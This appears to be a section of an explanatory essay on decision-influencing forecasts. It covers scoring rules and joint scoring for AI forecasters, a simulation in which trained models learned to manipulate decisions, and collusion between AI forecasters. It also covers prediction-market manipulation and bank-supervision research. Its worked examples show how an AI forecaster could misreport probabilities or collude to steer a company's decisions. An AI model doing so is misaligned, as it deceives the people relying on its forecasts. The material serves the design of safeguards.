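The company can reward an AI according to how the launch turns out, which gives it a positive reason to point to the better season. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) studies an expert who recommends an action and predicts what will happen if the decision maker takes it. One way to encourage the best recommendation is to reward the expert in proportion to the decision maker's utility, a measure of how good each result is for the decision maker.

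Suppose the company pays the AI $1,000 if the launch succeeds and nothing if it fails. A spring launch has a 50% chance of success and an autumn launch has a 25% chance, so the AI can expect $500 if the company chooses spring and $250 if it chooses autumn. The AI no longer gains by understating the spring launch's chance of success. The method of Chen, Kash and colleagues mentioned earlier also asks a single expert to recommend an action, and it works for a broad class of decision makers' preferences.

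However, payment by results doesn't give the AI a reason to report accurate probabilities. It could report a 90% chance of success in spring instead of 50% and still expect $500. Boeken and colleagues fix this by adding a score for the accuracy of the AI's forecast for the action taken. The score must be too small to make a worse action attractive, so the company needs to know the smallest possible difference in value between any two actions.

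Suppose the AI's reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the company knows that the two seasons' chances of success differ by more than 10 percentage points. The company can then add to that reward 0.1 times an accuracy score that runs from 0 to 1, such as one minus the Brier loss. An honest AI expects a total of 0.575 from the spring launch, while one that steers the company to autumn expects about 0.33. If the company multiplied the accuracy score by 10 instead, the AI would expect 8.375 from steering the company to autumn and only 8 from the spring launch.

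The harder problem is specifying the utility completely. If a hospital rewarded an AI for each patient who survived, the AI would have a reason to recommend extra care for the patients in the earlier example, whose risk of death falls from 90% to 20% with that care. But it would also have a reason to recommend extra care for patients who would barely benefit, even if others needed the beds more, unless the reward accounted for the effect on those others. A company that rewarded an AI for first-year sales might get recommendations to launch products that sold well and later proved unsafe.

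The hospital or company could wait and judge each result as a whole instead of writing a formula in advance. The AI's reward would then depend on what the judges noticed and whether they could foresee harms that hadn't yet appeared.

These gaps matter more for an AI than for a consultant on a bonus, because training may make the reward the AI's main goal. Someone who offers a consultant a bonus can guess how the consultant will weigh it against their pay and reputation. Rewarding an AI for successful launches may give it a stake in the outcome that it didn't have before. It also breaks the rule of consequence-invariant training, which forbids updating a model on what its predictions cause. If the AI can affect the launch in other ways, such as by writing the advertisements, the reward gives it a reason to use those too.

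## Using several forecasters against each other

A company can use two AI forecasters and have them compete. Under Hudson's proposed joint scoring rule, each forecaster receives its own accuracy score minus the average of the others' scores, so with two forecasters, one forecaster's gain is the other's loss. Othman and Sandholm's proof that an accuracy score can't reliably lead a forecaster to reveal the best action doesn't apply here, because it covers only a forecaster working alone.

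### Why steering the decision stops paying

In the earlier example, a product had a 50% chance of success in spring and a 25% chance in autumn, and a single AI understated the spring figure because an autumn failure was easier to predict. Suppose the company also asks a second AI, B, which reports honestly. The managers choose the season with the highest forecast from either AI. These are the expected logarithmic scores when A reports 25% for autumn:

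| A's forecast for spring | Managers choose | A's score | B's score | A receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Spring | −0.693 | −0.693 | 0 |
| 20% | Spring | −0.916 | −0.693 | −0.223 |
| 20%, and the managers ignore B | Autumn | −0.562 | −0.562 | 0 |

In the second row, the managers still choose the spring launch because B forecasts 50%, so the company scores A's false figure. In the third row, A gets the managers to choose autumn but gains nothing, because the more predictable launch raises both forecasters' scores equally.

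Matching false forecasts wouldn't be stable either, because one AI could gain by switching. If both reported 20% for spring, the managers would choose autumn and each AI would receive zero. But if B switched to 50%, the managers would choose spring and B would beat A by 0.223. If both exaggerated autumn's chance to 60%, B could switch to the true 25%. The managers would still choose autumn because of A's 60%, and B would beat A by about 0.25. If the company scored the two AIs separately, both would prefer an autumn launch and neither would have a reason to correct the other's false forecast.

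The subtraction also helps with a plain forecast. Suppose the managers follow the average of the two forecasts for the launch whose true chance is 42% plus 0.3 times the forecast. If A raises its report to 67.5% and B reports the honest 60%, the true chance is 61.1%. Both AIs forecast the same launch, so the uncertainty term in the Brier loss is the same for both and cancels out. The difference between their expected losses then depends only on how far each report is from the true chance, and A's expected loss is 0.004 higher than B's.

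A company comparing vendors or versions of a model can have them forecast the same launches. When two versions forecast separate sets of 1,000 launches, the one that shades its forecasts has the better average about 64% of the time, as described earlier. When both forecast the same 1,000 launches, the honest one comes out ahead about 96% of the time.

### The theorem and its decision rules

Hudson's main theorem applies when two or more forecasters give conditional forecasts and the managers consider only the most favourable forecast for each option. In every equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing its own report alone, the managers choose the option they would choose if they knew the truth, and every forecaster reports honestly on that option.

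Forecasts for the rejected options are less reliable, because a forecaster usually neither gains nor loses by lying about them. But a large enough lie is risky under the logarithmic score. If A reported less than about 8% for autumn, B could report just over 50%, get the autumn launch and still beat A. Under the Brier score, B couldn't gain from this even if A reported 0%.

Hudson also proves that a score must set the forecasters against each other in this way if it treats all outcomes alike and gives this guarantee whatever the managers' preferences. The company therefore has to build in the competition deliberately, because ordinary accuracy scores won't create it.

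Managers who don't want to ignore the less favourable forecasts can average two forecasters' reports instead, provided they rank options by expected value or something similar. With more than two, averaging can fail. Suppose six forecasters all report 0% for spring and 25% for autumn. If one of them switched to 100% for spring and 0% for autumn, the averages would be 17% and 21%, so the managers would still choose autumn and the forecaster would lose points for its false autumn figure. No forecaster can gain by changing its report alone, so the company ends up with the worse season.

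Five of the six could correct this together by reporting 50% for spring, and all five would gain at the sixth's expense. In an earlier version of the paper, Hudson proves that averaging works for any number of forecasters if groups can cooperate like this. The managers could also pick one forecaster at random and take the option it rates highest.

Managers can get honest figures for several options by choosing at random among them. Chen and colleagues' method for a single forecaster gave every option some chance of being chosen, but joint scoring lets managers leave out options they would never accept. A hospital, for example, wouldn't have to withhold care from patients who need it. Another rule always picks an option on which the forecasters disagree. In theory this makes them honest about everything, but in practice small errors would cause disagreements everywhere and the choice would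 be close to random.

As with a single forecaster, each option has to specify whatever the forecast might influence, such as the budget for a spring launch. Adding these details quickly increases the number of options, but managers can search them by repeatedly splitting the list in half and asking which half is better. With 1,024 options, that takes ten comparisons.

### Training models to compete

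Hudson tested joint scoring in a simulation with eight possible actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker with random preferences usually chose the actions that looked best. The training deliberately accounted for how each forecast changed the decision, so without a safeguard it rewarded manipulation.

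Some models trained without a safeguard and others trained against an opponent. The opponent was either a frozen copy of the model, which made identical forecasts, or a second forecast from the same model with parts of its network randomly switched off, so that the two forecasts differed. A model always ties with its frozen copy, but it still learns because the training calculates how the model's score would change if its forecast changed and the copy's stayed the same.

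The models without an opponent became the most accurate about the actions the decision maker took. But their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. When a model was badly wrong about an action, training pushed it to steer the decision maker away from that action, so the error remained. With either kind of opponent, accuracy across all the actions rose and the decision maker's results kept improving.

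Hudson then retrained models that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between two differing forecasts removed the manipulation faster and more fully than retraining in which forecasts had no influence on decisions. Competition against an identical copy worked about as well as that retraining. The results changed little when Hudson used the Brier score, averaged the forecasts or had more than two models compete.

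These were small models in an invented world, and each one competed against itself. A language model also learns most of what it knows from text that its forecasts never affected. Subtracting an opponent's score changes nothing during that stage of training, because the model's report can't alter the opponent's score. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson agrees that the incentive isn't easy to build into this stage. The developer would have to add training on decisions that respond to forecasts. Training on real decisions would break the rule of consequence-invariant training.

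### When one forecaster knows more than the other

The theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Suppose A does, but B honestly reports a mistaken belief that the chance of success is 40% in spring and 45% in autumn. If A reports the true 50% for spring, the managers choose spring. B is off by 10 points there, so A wins by 0.01 on the Brier score. If A instead reports 40% for spring, the managers choose autumn, the worse launch, because of B's 45%. B is off by 20 points there, so A wins by 0.04, four times its margin when it reports the truth.

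Hudson leaves the case where forecasters have different information for later work. A company can reduce the risk by giving both AIs all the evidence it has, but it can't give them the same training or ability.

A fixed benchmark has the same weakness as a poorly informed rival. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) scores AI agents by how far they beat the price on a betting site. This suits events the agents can't affect. But if the benchmark put both seasons at 50%, an AI could beat it by 0.0625 in autumn and not at all in spring, so it would have an incentive to favour an autumn launch. A commenter on *Conditional Prediction with Zero-Sum Training Solves Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* points out that subsidising a market creates the same problem, because the organiser's starting price may be less accurate for some actions than for others.

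### Forecasters that want the same thing

The amounts the forecasters receive always add up to zero, so two forecasters that care only about those amounts can't both gain by colluding. But both can gain if they also share another interest. Suppose the company funds a launch only if both AIs report at least 60%, and training has given each a preference for approval worth 0.04 on the Brier scale.

For a launch with a 45% chance of success, both AIs can report 60%. Their scores cancel out, so neither loses points for the lie, whereas a single AI telling it would lose accuracy points. An AI that switched to 45% would win 0.0225 points from the other but lose the approval, which it values more. If each could count on the other not to switch, they could get even a hopeless launch approved without losing points. Cooperation between forecasters protects the company only if someone outside the group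 stands to lose.

Two copies of one model might not even need to communicate, because each could work out what the other would report by considering what it would report itself.

### How alike current models are

In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four AI agents from different developers forecast all 104 matches of the tournament. The agents could search the web and made their forecasts about a day before kick-off. All four agreed on the most likely result in 92% of matches. In the other eight matches, three agreed and one dissented, and the betting odds were close to even.

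All four agents gave probabilities that followed the betting market's odds almost exactly, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. Yet one agent mentioned the odds in every forecast and another in only 12%. None of the agents beat the market's Brier score.

The agents' agreement isn't evidence of collusion. They worked separately, their forecasts couldn't affect a match, and competent people who had read the same news and odds would probably have agreed too. Honest models agree most of the time, so a company can't treat agreement as a warning of collusion. Agreement is also weak evidence that the models are right. When all four agents picked the same result, they were right about two-thirds of the time, which is about the same as each agent's record over all 104 matches.

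*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of three older models on 568 questions. It averaged 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because an upset that nobody could foresee makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

To see what such a correlation costs, a company can use a formula that *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces to the statistician Leslie Kish. If *n* forecasters have errors with a correlation of *r*, averaging them reduces error as much as averaging this many independent forecasters:

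*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and adding more equally correlated models would never raise that above 1.3. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1.

Using better models may not make the forecasters' errors less alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more similar among accurate models, and among models that shared a developer or a basic design. Choosing models from different developers should therefore reduce the overlap, though the World Cup agents show how much can remain.

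### Manipulating prediction markets

Prediction markets also rely on competition. A trader who pushes a price away from the true probability gives everyone else a chance to profit by pushing it back. Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter (2006) tested this in a laboratory market where they paid some traders extra for high prices. Those traders bid higher, but the others compensated by changing which trades they accepted, and prices were as accurate as they were without manipulation.

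Manipulators may even make a prediction market's prices more accurate. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a market in which the other traders don't know which price the manipulator wants. The manipulator's trades make it more profitable to be well informed, so more traders look for information.

Trials in real markets disagree about how long a distortion lasts. Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, studied attacks by other people on TradeSports, a betting site, and made trades of their own in the Iowa Electronic Markets. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran a much larger experiment on the site Manifold:

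| Market | Push | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| TradeSports, October 2004 | One trader cut the price of a Bush victory from 54 to 10 in three minutes | Minutes |
| Iowa, 2000 election | 11 trades totalling $3,116, about 2% of all trading, moved prices by about 4% on average | Half gone in two hours, all of it within 12 |
| Manifold, 2023–24 | Random bets moved prices up or down by five points, or left them alone, in 817 markets | More than half still there after 60 days |

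On Manifold, the gap between the markets pushed up and those pushed down began at ten points. It was 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. This is the strongest evidence on how long small distortions last, because the markets were randomly assigned and there were many of them. Most Manifold markets are small, however. Those in the sample averaged 27 traders, whereas about 1,000 people traded in the Iowa market on the presidential election.

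Within a week, prices reversed 33% of the push in Manifold markets with an above-median number of traders and 17% in the rest. They reversed 47% in markets whose question also appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus and 23% in the others, although that difference could be due to chance. A trader with no other source may treat the price itself as evidence and so have no reason to correct it.

Manifold traders mostly bet for charity donations and status, but Rasooly and Rozzi got broadly similar results in 110 markets that paid out in dollars. They suspect that a price push of the same size would last longer in a very large market, because reversing it costs more and other traders are more likely to think an expensive trade was based on good information. Nobody has tested this, but Rhode and Strumpf found that prices recovered more slowly late in the Iowa campaign, when the market was larger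 and recovery took about a day.

A brief distortion of a market price can be enough to serve a manipulator's purpose. The October attack on TradeSports cost about $20,000 and got wide press coverage, at a time when a full-page advertisement in the *Wall Street Journal* cost about $200,000. A company that uses a market price should average it over a day or more.

AI forecasters that use betting odds face the same danger. If the World Cup agents took their probabilities from the betting market, anyone who moved the odds could have moved all four forecasts at once.

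### When more traders don't help

Competition corrects the price of an election bet because the votes determine the payout, whatever the price was. But when managers act on a share's price, the price can change what the share is worth. In the earlier example, a speculator's selling led managers to cancel a sound launch, and the cancellation made the low price correct.

Suppose another trader knows that demand is strong and that the launch would add $36 to each share. The price has fallen to $2 because other traders expect the managers to cancel. If the trader buys a share and the managers do cancel, the trader loses $2. The trader profits only if the purchase helps change the managers' minds. One small trader can't do that, and a thousand small traders may each leave it to the others. A large trader could buy enough shares to change the decision, but would pay the whole cost of trying and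 share the benefit with every other shareholder.

A company could run a decision market on the launch, which would give the informed trader another way to profit as long as the launch still had some chance of going ahead.

### Choosing and combining forecasters

Two forecasters are enough for Hudson's theorem. At a correlation of 0.77, a third raises the number of independent forecasters they are worth only from 1.13 to 1.18, so it is seldom worth another fee if its errors are as similar as those of the first two. It matters more which two the company chooses:

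| Pair | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model | They know the same things, as the theorem assumes, and the second is cheap | They share mistakes and any goal from training, and can predict each other's lies |
| Models from two developers | They are less likely to share a goal or a mistake | One may gain by steering the company to where the other is weak, and the company has two sets of training records to check |

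When the main worry is a hidden preference for approval or cancellation, forecasters from two developers are the better choice, because joint scoring doesn't correct a preference that both forecasters share. The company should give both models the same evidence and collect their forecasts before either sees the other's. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov keep the forecasts separate by having each agent submit a coded version of its forecast, which it can't later change, and reveal the forecast after the deadline.

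The company should decide in advance what to do when the forecasters disagree. Taking the more favourable forecast fits the theorem but makes the company too optimistic. If two honest forecasts each have independent errors of about ten points, the higher one will be almost six points too high on average. Averaging wastes less information, but it makes it easier for a better-informed AI to hide a good option. Following one forecaster chosen at random avoids some of these incentive problems but ignores half the advice.

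When the AIs' forecasts differ widely, the company can also pause and ask people to investigate. This takes time, and an AI could deliberately delay a launch by disagreeing. The company should investigate some cases where the AIs agree too, because otherwise it will never check a mistake or a lie that both share.

The company still needs an outcome it can score whether or not it launches. Otherwise, an AI that expects to lose the comparison will have a reason to get the launch cancelled. The company could avoid this by asking each AI to forecast the year's profit both with and without the launch. The comparison also takes many cases. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that an agent whose true Brier score is 0.02 better than the market's needs about 350 resolved questions to have an 80% chance of showing it. A company with 20 launches a year would need more than 17 years to reach that number,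 so it would also have to score the AIs on smaller, more frequent questions, such as each month's sales.

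## Deciding how strictly decisions should follow the forecast

A central bank could try to hold inflation at 2% by watching private forecasts and changing interest rates whenever the forecasts drift from 2%. Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, found that a strict version of this policy typically has no equilibrium, meaning no set of forecasts that would still be correct once the bank had responded to them.

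Suppose, for example, that forecasters have noticed either a jump in oil prices, which would push inflation to 4%, or a fall in demand, which would pull it down to 1%. The bank should raise interest rates in the first case and cut them in the second. But forecasters who trust the bank to do this will predict 2% in both cases, and a bank that sees only that forecast can't tell whether to raise or cut rates. If it leaves them alone, inflation will be 4% or 1% and the forecasts will be wrong.

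In the earlier example, the policy maker could see and offset every shock, so a forecaster could safely report 2% every time. This bank relies on forecasters to see the shocks, but if it offset them all, the forecasts would no longer reveal them. Bernanke and Woodford also found that looser rules based on forecasts are prone to having several equilibria. They concluded that a central bank needs its own model of the economy, however useful private forecasts may be.

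### One price, two kinds of bank

In *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009) worked out how much the decision maker has to know when the decision is a corrective action, which is an intervention made because a price or forecast is bad. For example, a board may replace a failing chief executive, or a supervisor may rescue a bank.

Suppose a supervisor wants to rescue any bank worth less than 50, and a rescue adds 20 to a bank's value. Traders know what each bank is worth, and the price includes any rescue they expect:

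| Bank's value without a rescue | Does the supervisor rescue it? | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Yes | 45 |
| 40 | Yes | 60 |
| 60 | No | 60 |
| 75 | No | 75 |

A price of 60 could belong to a sound bank worth 60 or to a failing bank worth 40 that the supervisor will rescue. Every price from 50 up to 70 is ambiguous in this way.

Now suppose the supervisor's examiners can estimate any bank's value to within 10. They will estimate the failing bank at 50 or less and the sound one at 50 or more, so the supervisor can identify the bank from the price and the estimate together. The estimate alone wouldn't be enough, since a bank estimated at 48 could be worth anywhere from 38 to 58.

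Two banks with the same price differ in value by the amount a rescue adds. The supervisor can therefore separate them if its own error is always less than half that amount. Bond and colleagues find three regimes:

| Largest error in the supervisor's own estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| Well below half the effect of a rescue | The supervisor rescues exactly the banks it wants to, and no other equilibrium exists |
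| Just below half | That equilibrium still exists, but so do others with too many or too few rescues |
| Above half | The supervisor can't rescue exactly the right banks, and if its error is large enough, no equilibrium exists |

Whether the middle regime arises depends on how the security's price varies with the bank's value. It doesn't arise in the example, where the price moves one for one with that value. But shareholders can't lose more than they invested, so a share price falls more and more slowly as a bank gets weaker. Suppose traders expect the supervisor to rescue some banks worth slightly more than 50. This lifts those banks' share prices to the level of somewhat weaker banks. The banks that share a price are now less than 20 apart, so the supervisor can't always tell them apart and rescues some of the stronger ones by mistake, as the traders expected. If the supervisor instead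 uses the price of a bank's debt, which stops rising once repayment is nearly certain, it rescues too few banks.

In the example, where a rescue adds the same amount to every bank, no equilibrium exists once the error exceeds 10. Bond and Goldstein (2009) give a short proof for a supervisor with no information of its own in *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention*. Suppose every bank had a different price. The supervisor could then work out each bank's value and would rescue those below 50, but that would give the banks worth 40 and 60 the same price, which contradicts the assumption. Suppose instead that two banks with different values shared a price. The supervisor would have to treat them alike, so their values would still differ and their prices would too, which is again a contradiction.

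If the supervisor ignored prices, it would treat all banks alike and the prices would reveal every bank's value. They stop revealing those values if the supervisor acts on them. Bond and colleagues interpret the missing equilibrium as a breakdown of trade, in which dealers refuse to quote prices for some banks because they would lose money.

In theory, the difficulty disappears when the action lowers the price. If the supervisor closed weak banks and sold their assets cheaply, reducing their value by 20, banks below 50 would trade below 30 and the rest at 50 or more, so no two banks would share a price.

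Some evidence suggests that expected help does make actual market prices less informative. In *Self-Destroying Prophecies?*, Birchler and Facchinetti (2007) describe a study in which DeYoung, Flannery and colleagues (2001) found that investors demanded a smaller interest premium on troubled banks' bonds after an unexpectedly poor examination. DeYoung and colleagues concluded that investors expected the bad result to make supervisors step in.

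### An AI that flags failing machines

A factory that uses an AI to schedule repairs can face the same problem. Suppose the operator asks for each machine's chance of running through the month and wants to repair any machine whose chance without a repair is below 50%. A repair raises that chance by 20 percentage points. If the AI accounts for the repairs it expects, a forecast of 60% could mean that the machine has a 60% chance without a repair, or that it has a 40% chance and the AI expects the operator to repair it. An operator who knows nothing else about the machines can't make the right decision in both cases.

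Repairing every machine with a forecast below 50% wouldn't help, because no forecast would then be correct for a machine with a 40% chance, as with the launches in the emergency-team example.

Unlike a bank supervisor relying on a share price, the operator can ask the AI for a conditional forecast of how the machine would do without a repair. But the operator couldn't score that forecast for any machine that was repaired. An AI trained on the factory's maintenance records may also have learned how often bad machines run after a repair, and so report a 60% chance of running for a machine that badly needs one. The operator would need other information to notice the error.

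### The remedies and their AI counterparts

Bond and colleagues consider five ways to make prices usable again. Each has a counterpart for the factory:

| Remedy for the supervisor | Counterpart for the operator | Does it work if the decision maker's own information is poor? |
|---|---|---|
| Improve its own estimates | Inspect the machines independently | It makes the information better |
| Watch several securities | Ask for several forecasts | No |
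| Publish its own estimate before trading | Give the AI the inspection results | No |
| Set up a market on whether it will intervene | Ask the AI how likely a repair is | Yes, in theory |
| Commit to a rule based on the price | Commit to a rule based on the forecast | Partly |

The first is the most important. The supervisor still needs examiners even though the model assumes that traders know each bank's value exactly. For the factory, inspections would have to be accurate to within 10 points when a repair adds 20. An adjustment that adds four points would require accuracy to within two, although fewer forecasts would then be ambiguous. These limits assume that an inspector's error never exceeds them, and an inspector who is occasionally wrong by 30 points will occasionally repair the wrong machine.

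Watching both share and debt prices removes the middle regime, because share prices can't support an equilibrium with too few rescues and debt prices can't support one with too many. It doesn't help a supervisor whose own estimates are poor, since both prices include the expected rescue. Similarly, a second forecast of the machine's monthly output would reflect the expected repair as much as the first did. The operator would learn more from a fact that the repair can't change, such as how worn a part was this morning.

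Publishing the supervisor's estimate also removes the middle regime. The mistaken rescues there depended on traders not knowing what the supervisor would do, and the estimate lets them work it out. Bond and colleagues warn that a bank may be less willing to let examiners in if it expects them to publish what they find. Inspecting a machine doesn't raise this problem, but an AI that has seen the inspection results no longer provides an independent check on them. If it has a stake in the repair, it could also use the results to choose a lie that the inspection can't expose.

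A market on the intervention itself works however little the supervisor knows. Traders buy and sell a ticket that pays $1 if the supervisor rescues the bank, so the price of the ticket gives the chance of a rescue. In the example,

bank's value = share price − 20 × ticket price.

If the share price is 60, the bank is worth 40 when the ticket trades at $1 and 60 when it trades at zero. This works only if everyone can verify whether a rescue happened. An operator could likewise ask the AI for the chance that the machine will run and the chance that it will be repaired, then do the same subtraction.

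Commitment gives up some accuracy to ensure that a correct forecast exists. If the supervisor acts on the price alone, two banks with the same price get the same treatment, so every bank must have its own price. The preferred policy doesn't allow this. Bond and colleagues prove that the supervisor must depart from it over a range of values at least as wide as the effect of a rescue, which is 20 in the example.

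Under one such rule, the factory would repair every machine with a forecast below 70%, none with a forecast above about 72%, and those in between with a probability that falls steadily from one to zero as the forecast rises. A machine with a 60% chance of running without a repair would then get a forecast of 71% and a repair 55% of the time, which would make the forecast correct. The operator could work backwards from every forecast to the machine's condition. But about half of the machines whose chance without a repair is between 50% and 70% would get repairs that the operator thinks they don't need.

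### When to rely less on an informative price

Bond and colleagues take the traders' knowledge as given. In practice, how much of that knowledge gets into the price depends on how heavily traders bet on it. In *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices*, Bond and Goldstein (2015) show that a government can do better by committing to rely less on the price.

Bond and Goldstein (2011) set out the mechanism in an earlier version under the same title. Traders are assumed to dislike risk, and each takes a position proportional to the expected gain divided by the variance of the result. Suppose the government uses its own information to offset a tenth of any change in a firm's value. A trader who has spotted such a change then expects to gain 10% less on each share, but the variance falls by about 18% if the errors in the government's information are as large as the trader's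 own uncertainty. The trader therefore takes a position about 10% larger, and the price reflects more of what the trader knows.

An action based on the price doesn't reduce the trader's risk in this way, because the trader can also see the price and already knows how the government will respond. Traders therefore put less information into the price as the government gives it more weight.

The government would like to promise to give the price less weight than its accuracy justifies, but once trading is over, it will want to use all the information in the price. Bond and Goldstein suggest appointing an official who is overconfident about the government's own information. Their result holds only for moderate interventions. If the government in the example offset half of each change, the trader's expected gain and variance would both halve, so the trader would take no larger a position than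 without intervention.

The advice is reversed for an action that makes weak firms weaker, such as closing bad banks. The government's own information then adds to traders' risk, so the government should commit to following prices more closely.

In this model, two of the remedies above also have drawbacks. Adding more securities sometimes makes the prices less informative overall. Publishing what the government knows about a firm discourages trading because it gives away the knowledge that traders profit from, but publishing the government's policy goal encourages trading. Siemroth finds that policy makers should publish their information before trading starts if their objectives have a large effect on asset values, but that secrecy can otherwise be better.

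This argument for restraint applies to markets, including those where AI agents trade, but not to a single AI forecaster, which doesn't decide how much to bet. A different argument covers an AI with a stake in the decision. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) studies decisions based on data that people can distort. Suppose product managers exaggerate their sales forecasts, and the company's best rule, given how much they exaggerate now, is to add 70 cents to a launch budget for each extra dollar of forecast sales. The company would do better to commit to adding less than 70 cents, because managers would then gain less from exaggerating and their forecasts would become more informative.

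Like a raised approval threshold, this works only if the forecaster weighs its stake against accuracy. But a weaker response also helps when an AI shades its forecast to score better. It lowers the influence slope, which lowers the limit on how far the report can be from the truth.

### Price triggers in the laboratory

Contingent capital, which consists of bonds that turn into shares when a bank is in trouble, gives economists a practical reason to test these theories. The conversion reduces the bank's debts just when it would struggle to raise money. Some economists want a fall in the bank's share price to trigger it. *Using Economic Experiments to Improve Contingent Convertible Capital Bonds*, a 2018 commentary from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, reported that all the bonds issued by then used accounting figures instead, so there was no market evidence on price triggers.

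In *An Experimental Analysis of Contingent Capital with Market-Price Triggers*, Davis, Korenok and Prescott (2013) ran 34 laboratory sessions with 424 students. In each round, ten traders had 110 seconds to buy and sell an asset whose underlying value lay between $2 and $8. Six traders would receive that value for each unit they held, and four would receive 60 cents less. Traders knew their own figure but not which group they were in. A conversion then added or subtracted $2 from the asset's value, depending on the session. The right decision was to convert if the underlying value was below $5.

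In some sessions, a conversion happened automatically if the median price was below $5. In others, three students acted as regulators. They saw the median price but not the underlying value, and they earned money for deciding correctly. In a third version, traders could also trade a ticket that paid $1 if a conversion happened.

The automatic trigger has the problems that the theory predicts. Suppose an asset has an underlying value of $3.50 and a conversion adds $2. A price of $3.50 triggers the conversion, which makes the asset worth $5.50, but a price of $5.50 doesn't trigger it, which leaves the asset worth $3.50, so neither price is correct. If the conversion instead subtracts $2 and the underlying value is $5.50, both prices are correct, because the conversion happens at $3.50 but not at $5.50.

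Most mistakes happened when the value was close to $5:

| Who decides | Conversion adds $2, value $4.40–$4.99 | Conversion adds $2, value $5.00–$5.59 | Conversion takes off $2, value $5.00–$5.59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic trigger | 58% wrong | 8% wrong | 67% wrong |
| Regulator | 34% wrong | 50% wrong | 45% wrong |

Prices also became less accurate. In rounds where conversion was impossible, they were off by 14 to 28 cents on average. With an automatic trigger that added $2, they were off by about $1.60 when the value was just below $5.

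The last column shows the risk of relying on the theory alone. In theory, when a conversion lowers the value, each value has its own price and a regulator makes no mistakes. But many of the regulators apparently just converted whenever the price was below some cut-off.

The ticket helped the regulators least where they most needed it, although it should have solved the problem completely. When a conversion added $2, the ticket's average price was at least 77 cents for values below $5 and at most 14 cents for values of $5.60 or more, so it indicated the right decision. For values from $5.00 to $5.59, the average price was 52 cents, and the regulators did no better than they did without the ticket. An operator who asks an AI how likely a repair is may get a similarly useless answer for borderline machines, because the AI has to guess what an uncertain operator will do.

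A second experiment, with 234 students in 18 sessions, tested the effect of giving regulators access to independent information. In one version, each regulator had a 50% chance of learning the underlying value. Traders tended to behave as if the regulators always knew it, so prices misled the regulators who didn't. When conversion added $2, these uninformed regulators made so many mistakes that the automatic trigger did better overall, even though informed regulators made none. In another version, regulators could pay to wait for better information, and they waited too often.

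Davis and Prescott (2017) report that, across the treatments, regulators tended to make fewer mistakes than the automatic trigger when a conversion lowered the asset's value, but more when it raised the value. Repairs and rescues raise the value, so people who see only the forecast may do worse than a simple rule. An operator who inspects only some machines should tell the AI which ones.

### How supervisors use market prices

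Governments respond to prices in a crisis. Citigroup's shares fell from $13.99 to $3.77 in less than three weeks in November 2008, and Bond and Goldstein recount that an official report cited the fall in describing the decision to give the bank extraordinary assistance. But supervisors have resisted promising a response in advance. A Swiss supervisor told one of the two economists who wrote *Self-Destroying Prophecies?*, "I do not need a spring gun," meaning a trap that fires when someone trips a wire.

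A 2012 Federal Reserve proposal took a middle course. If market prices suggested that a large bank was unusually risky, Fed staff would have 30 days to report on its condition and consider whether to do more. Feldman and Schmidt (2012), in *Post-Crisis Use of Financial Market Data in Bank Supervision*, tested a similar system on 33 financial firms, ten of which had failed or needed a takeover during the financial crisis. A firm triggered a warning if one of its market signals stayed above the 95th percentile of its values over the previous five years for two months in a row.

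Seven of the ten troubled firms triggered at least one warning between March 2006 and January 2007, before the crisis began. Sixteen of the 23 healthier firms had also triggered one by April 2007. Supervisors changed their own ratings much later. Among 22 of the firms, they lowered one overall rating in 2007 and five in 2008.

Feldman and Schmidt argue that false alarms are acceptable when the only consequence is a review, but they oppose making any stronger action automatic. They worry that prices are noisy and that traders might push a rival bank's price past the threshold. They are less concerned about supervisors' actions feeding back into prices, partly because supervisors watch many markets. That is too optimistic if the supervisor's own information is poor, because in that case watching more securities doesn't help in Bond and colleagues' model.

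The same model gives another reason to favour reviews. An examination produces the independent estimate that the supervisor needs to interpret the price.

The test is limited because, as Birchler and Facchinetti point out, the evidence that market prices predict trouble at banks comes from a period when supervisors probably didn't react much to those prices. The prices may become less informative once traders expect a reaction. Similarly, an AI that predicted machine failures accurately during a trial, when nobody acted on its forecasts, has shown only that it can predict what happens without repairs.

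### Hard thresholds, gradual responses and human review

Birchler and Facchinetti show how a hard threshold for intervention can prevent the intervention it is meant to trigger. Suppose a supervisor promises to put new capital into any bank whose bonds yield five percentage points more than government bonds, and the new capital always makes the bank safe. No investor would sell the bonds at a price low enough to push the gap to five points, because the supervisor would then be about to make the bank safe. The supervisor would therefore never act, and the bank might fail.

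A gradual response can avoid this. Suppose the supervisor always halves a bank's risk of failure. If a bank's price implies a 3% risk, the risk would have been 6% without help, so the supervisor knows how much help to give. This works because riskier banks remain riskier after the help. A "zero tolerance" policy that brought every bank to the same level of safety would make all their prices alike.

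The factory could respond gradually by giving each machine enough maintenance to close half the gap between its chance of running and 70%:

| Chance of running without help | Correct forecast if repairs add 20 points to every machine below 50% | Correct forecast if maintenance closes half the gap to 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 60% | 55% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% |
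| 70% | 70% | 70% |

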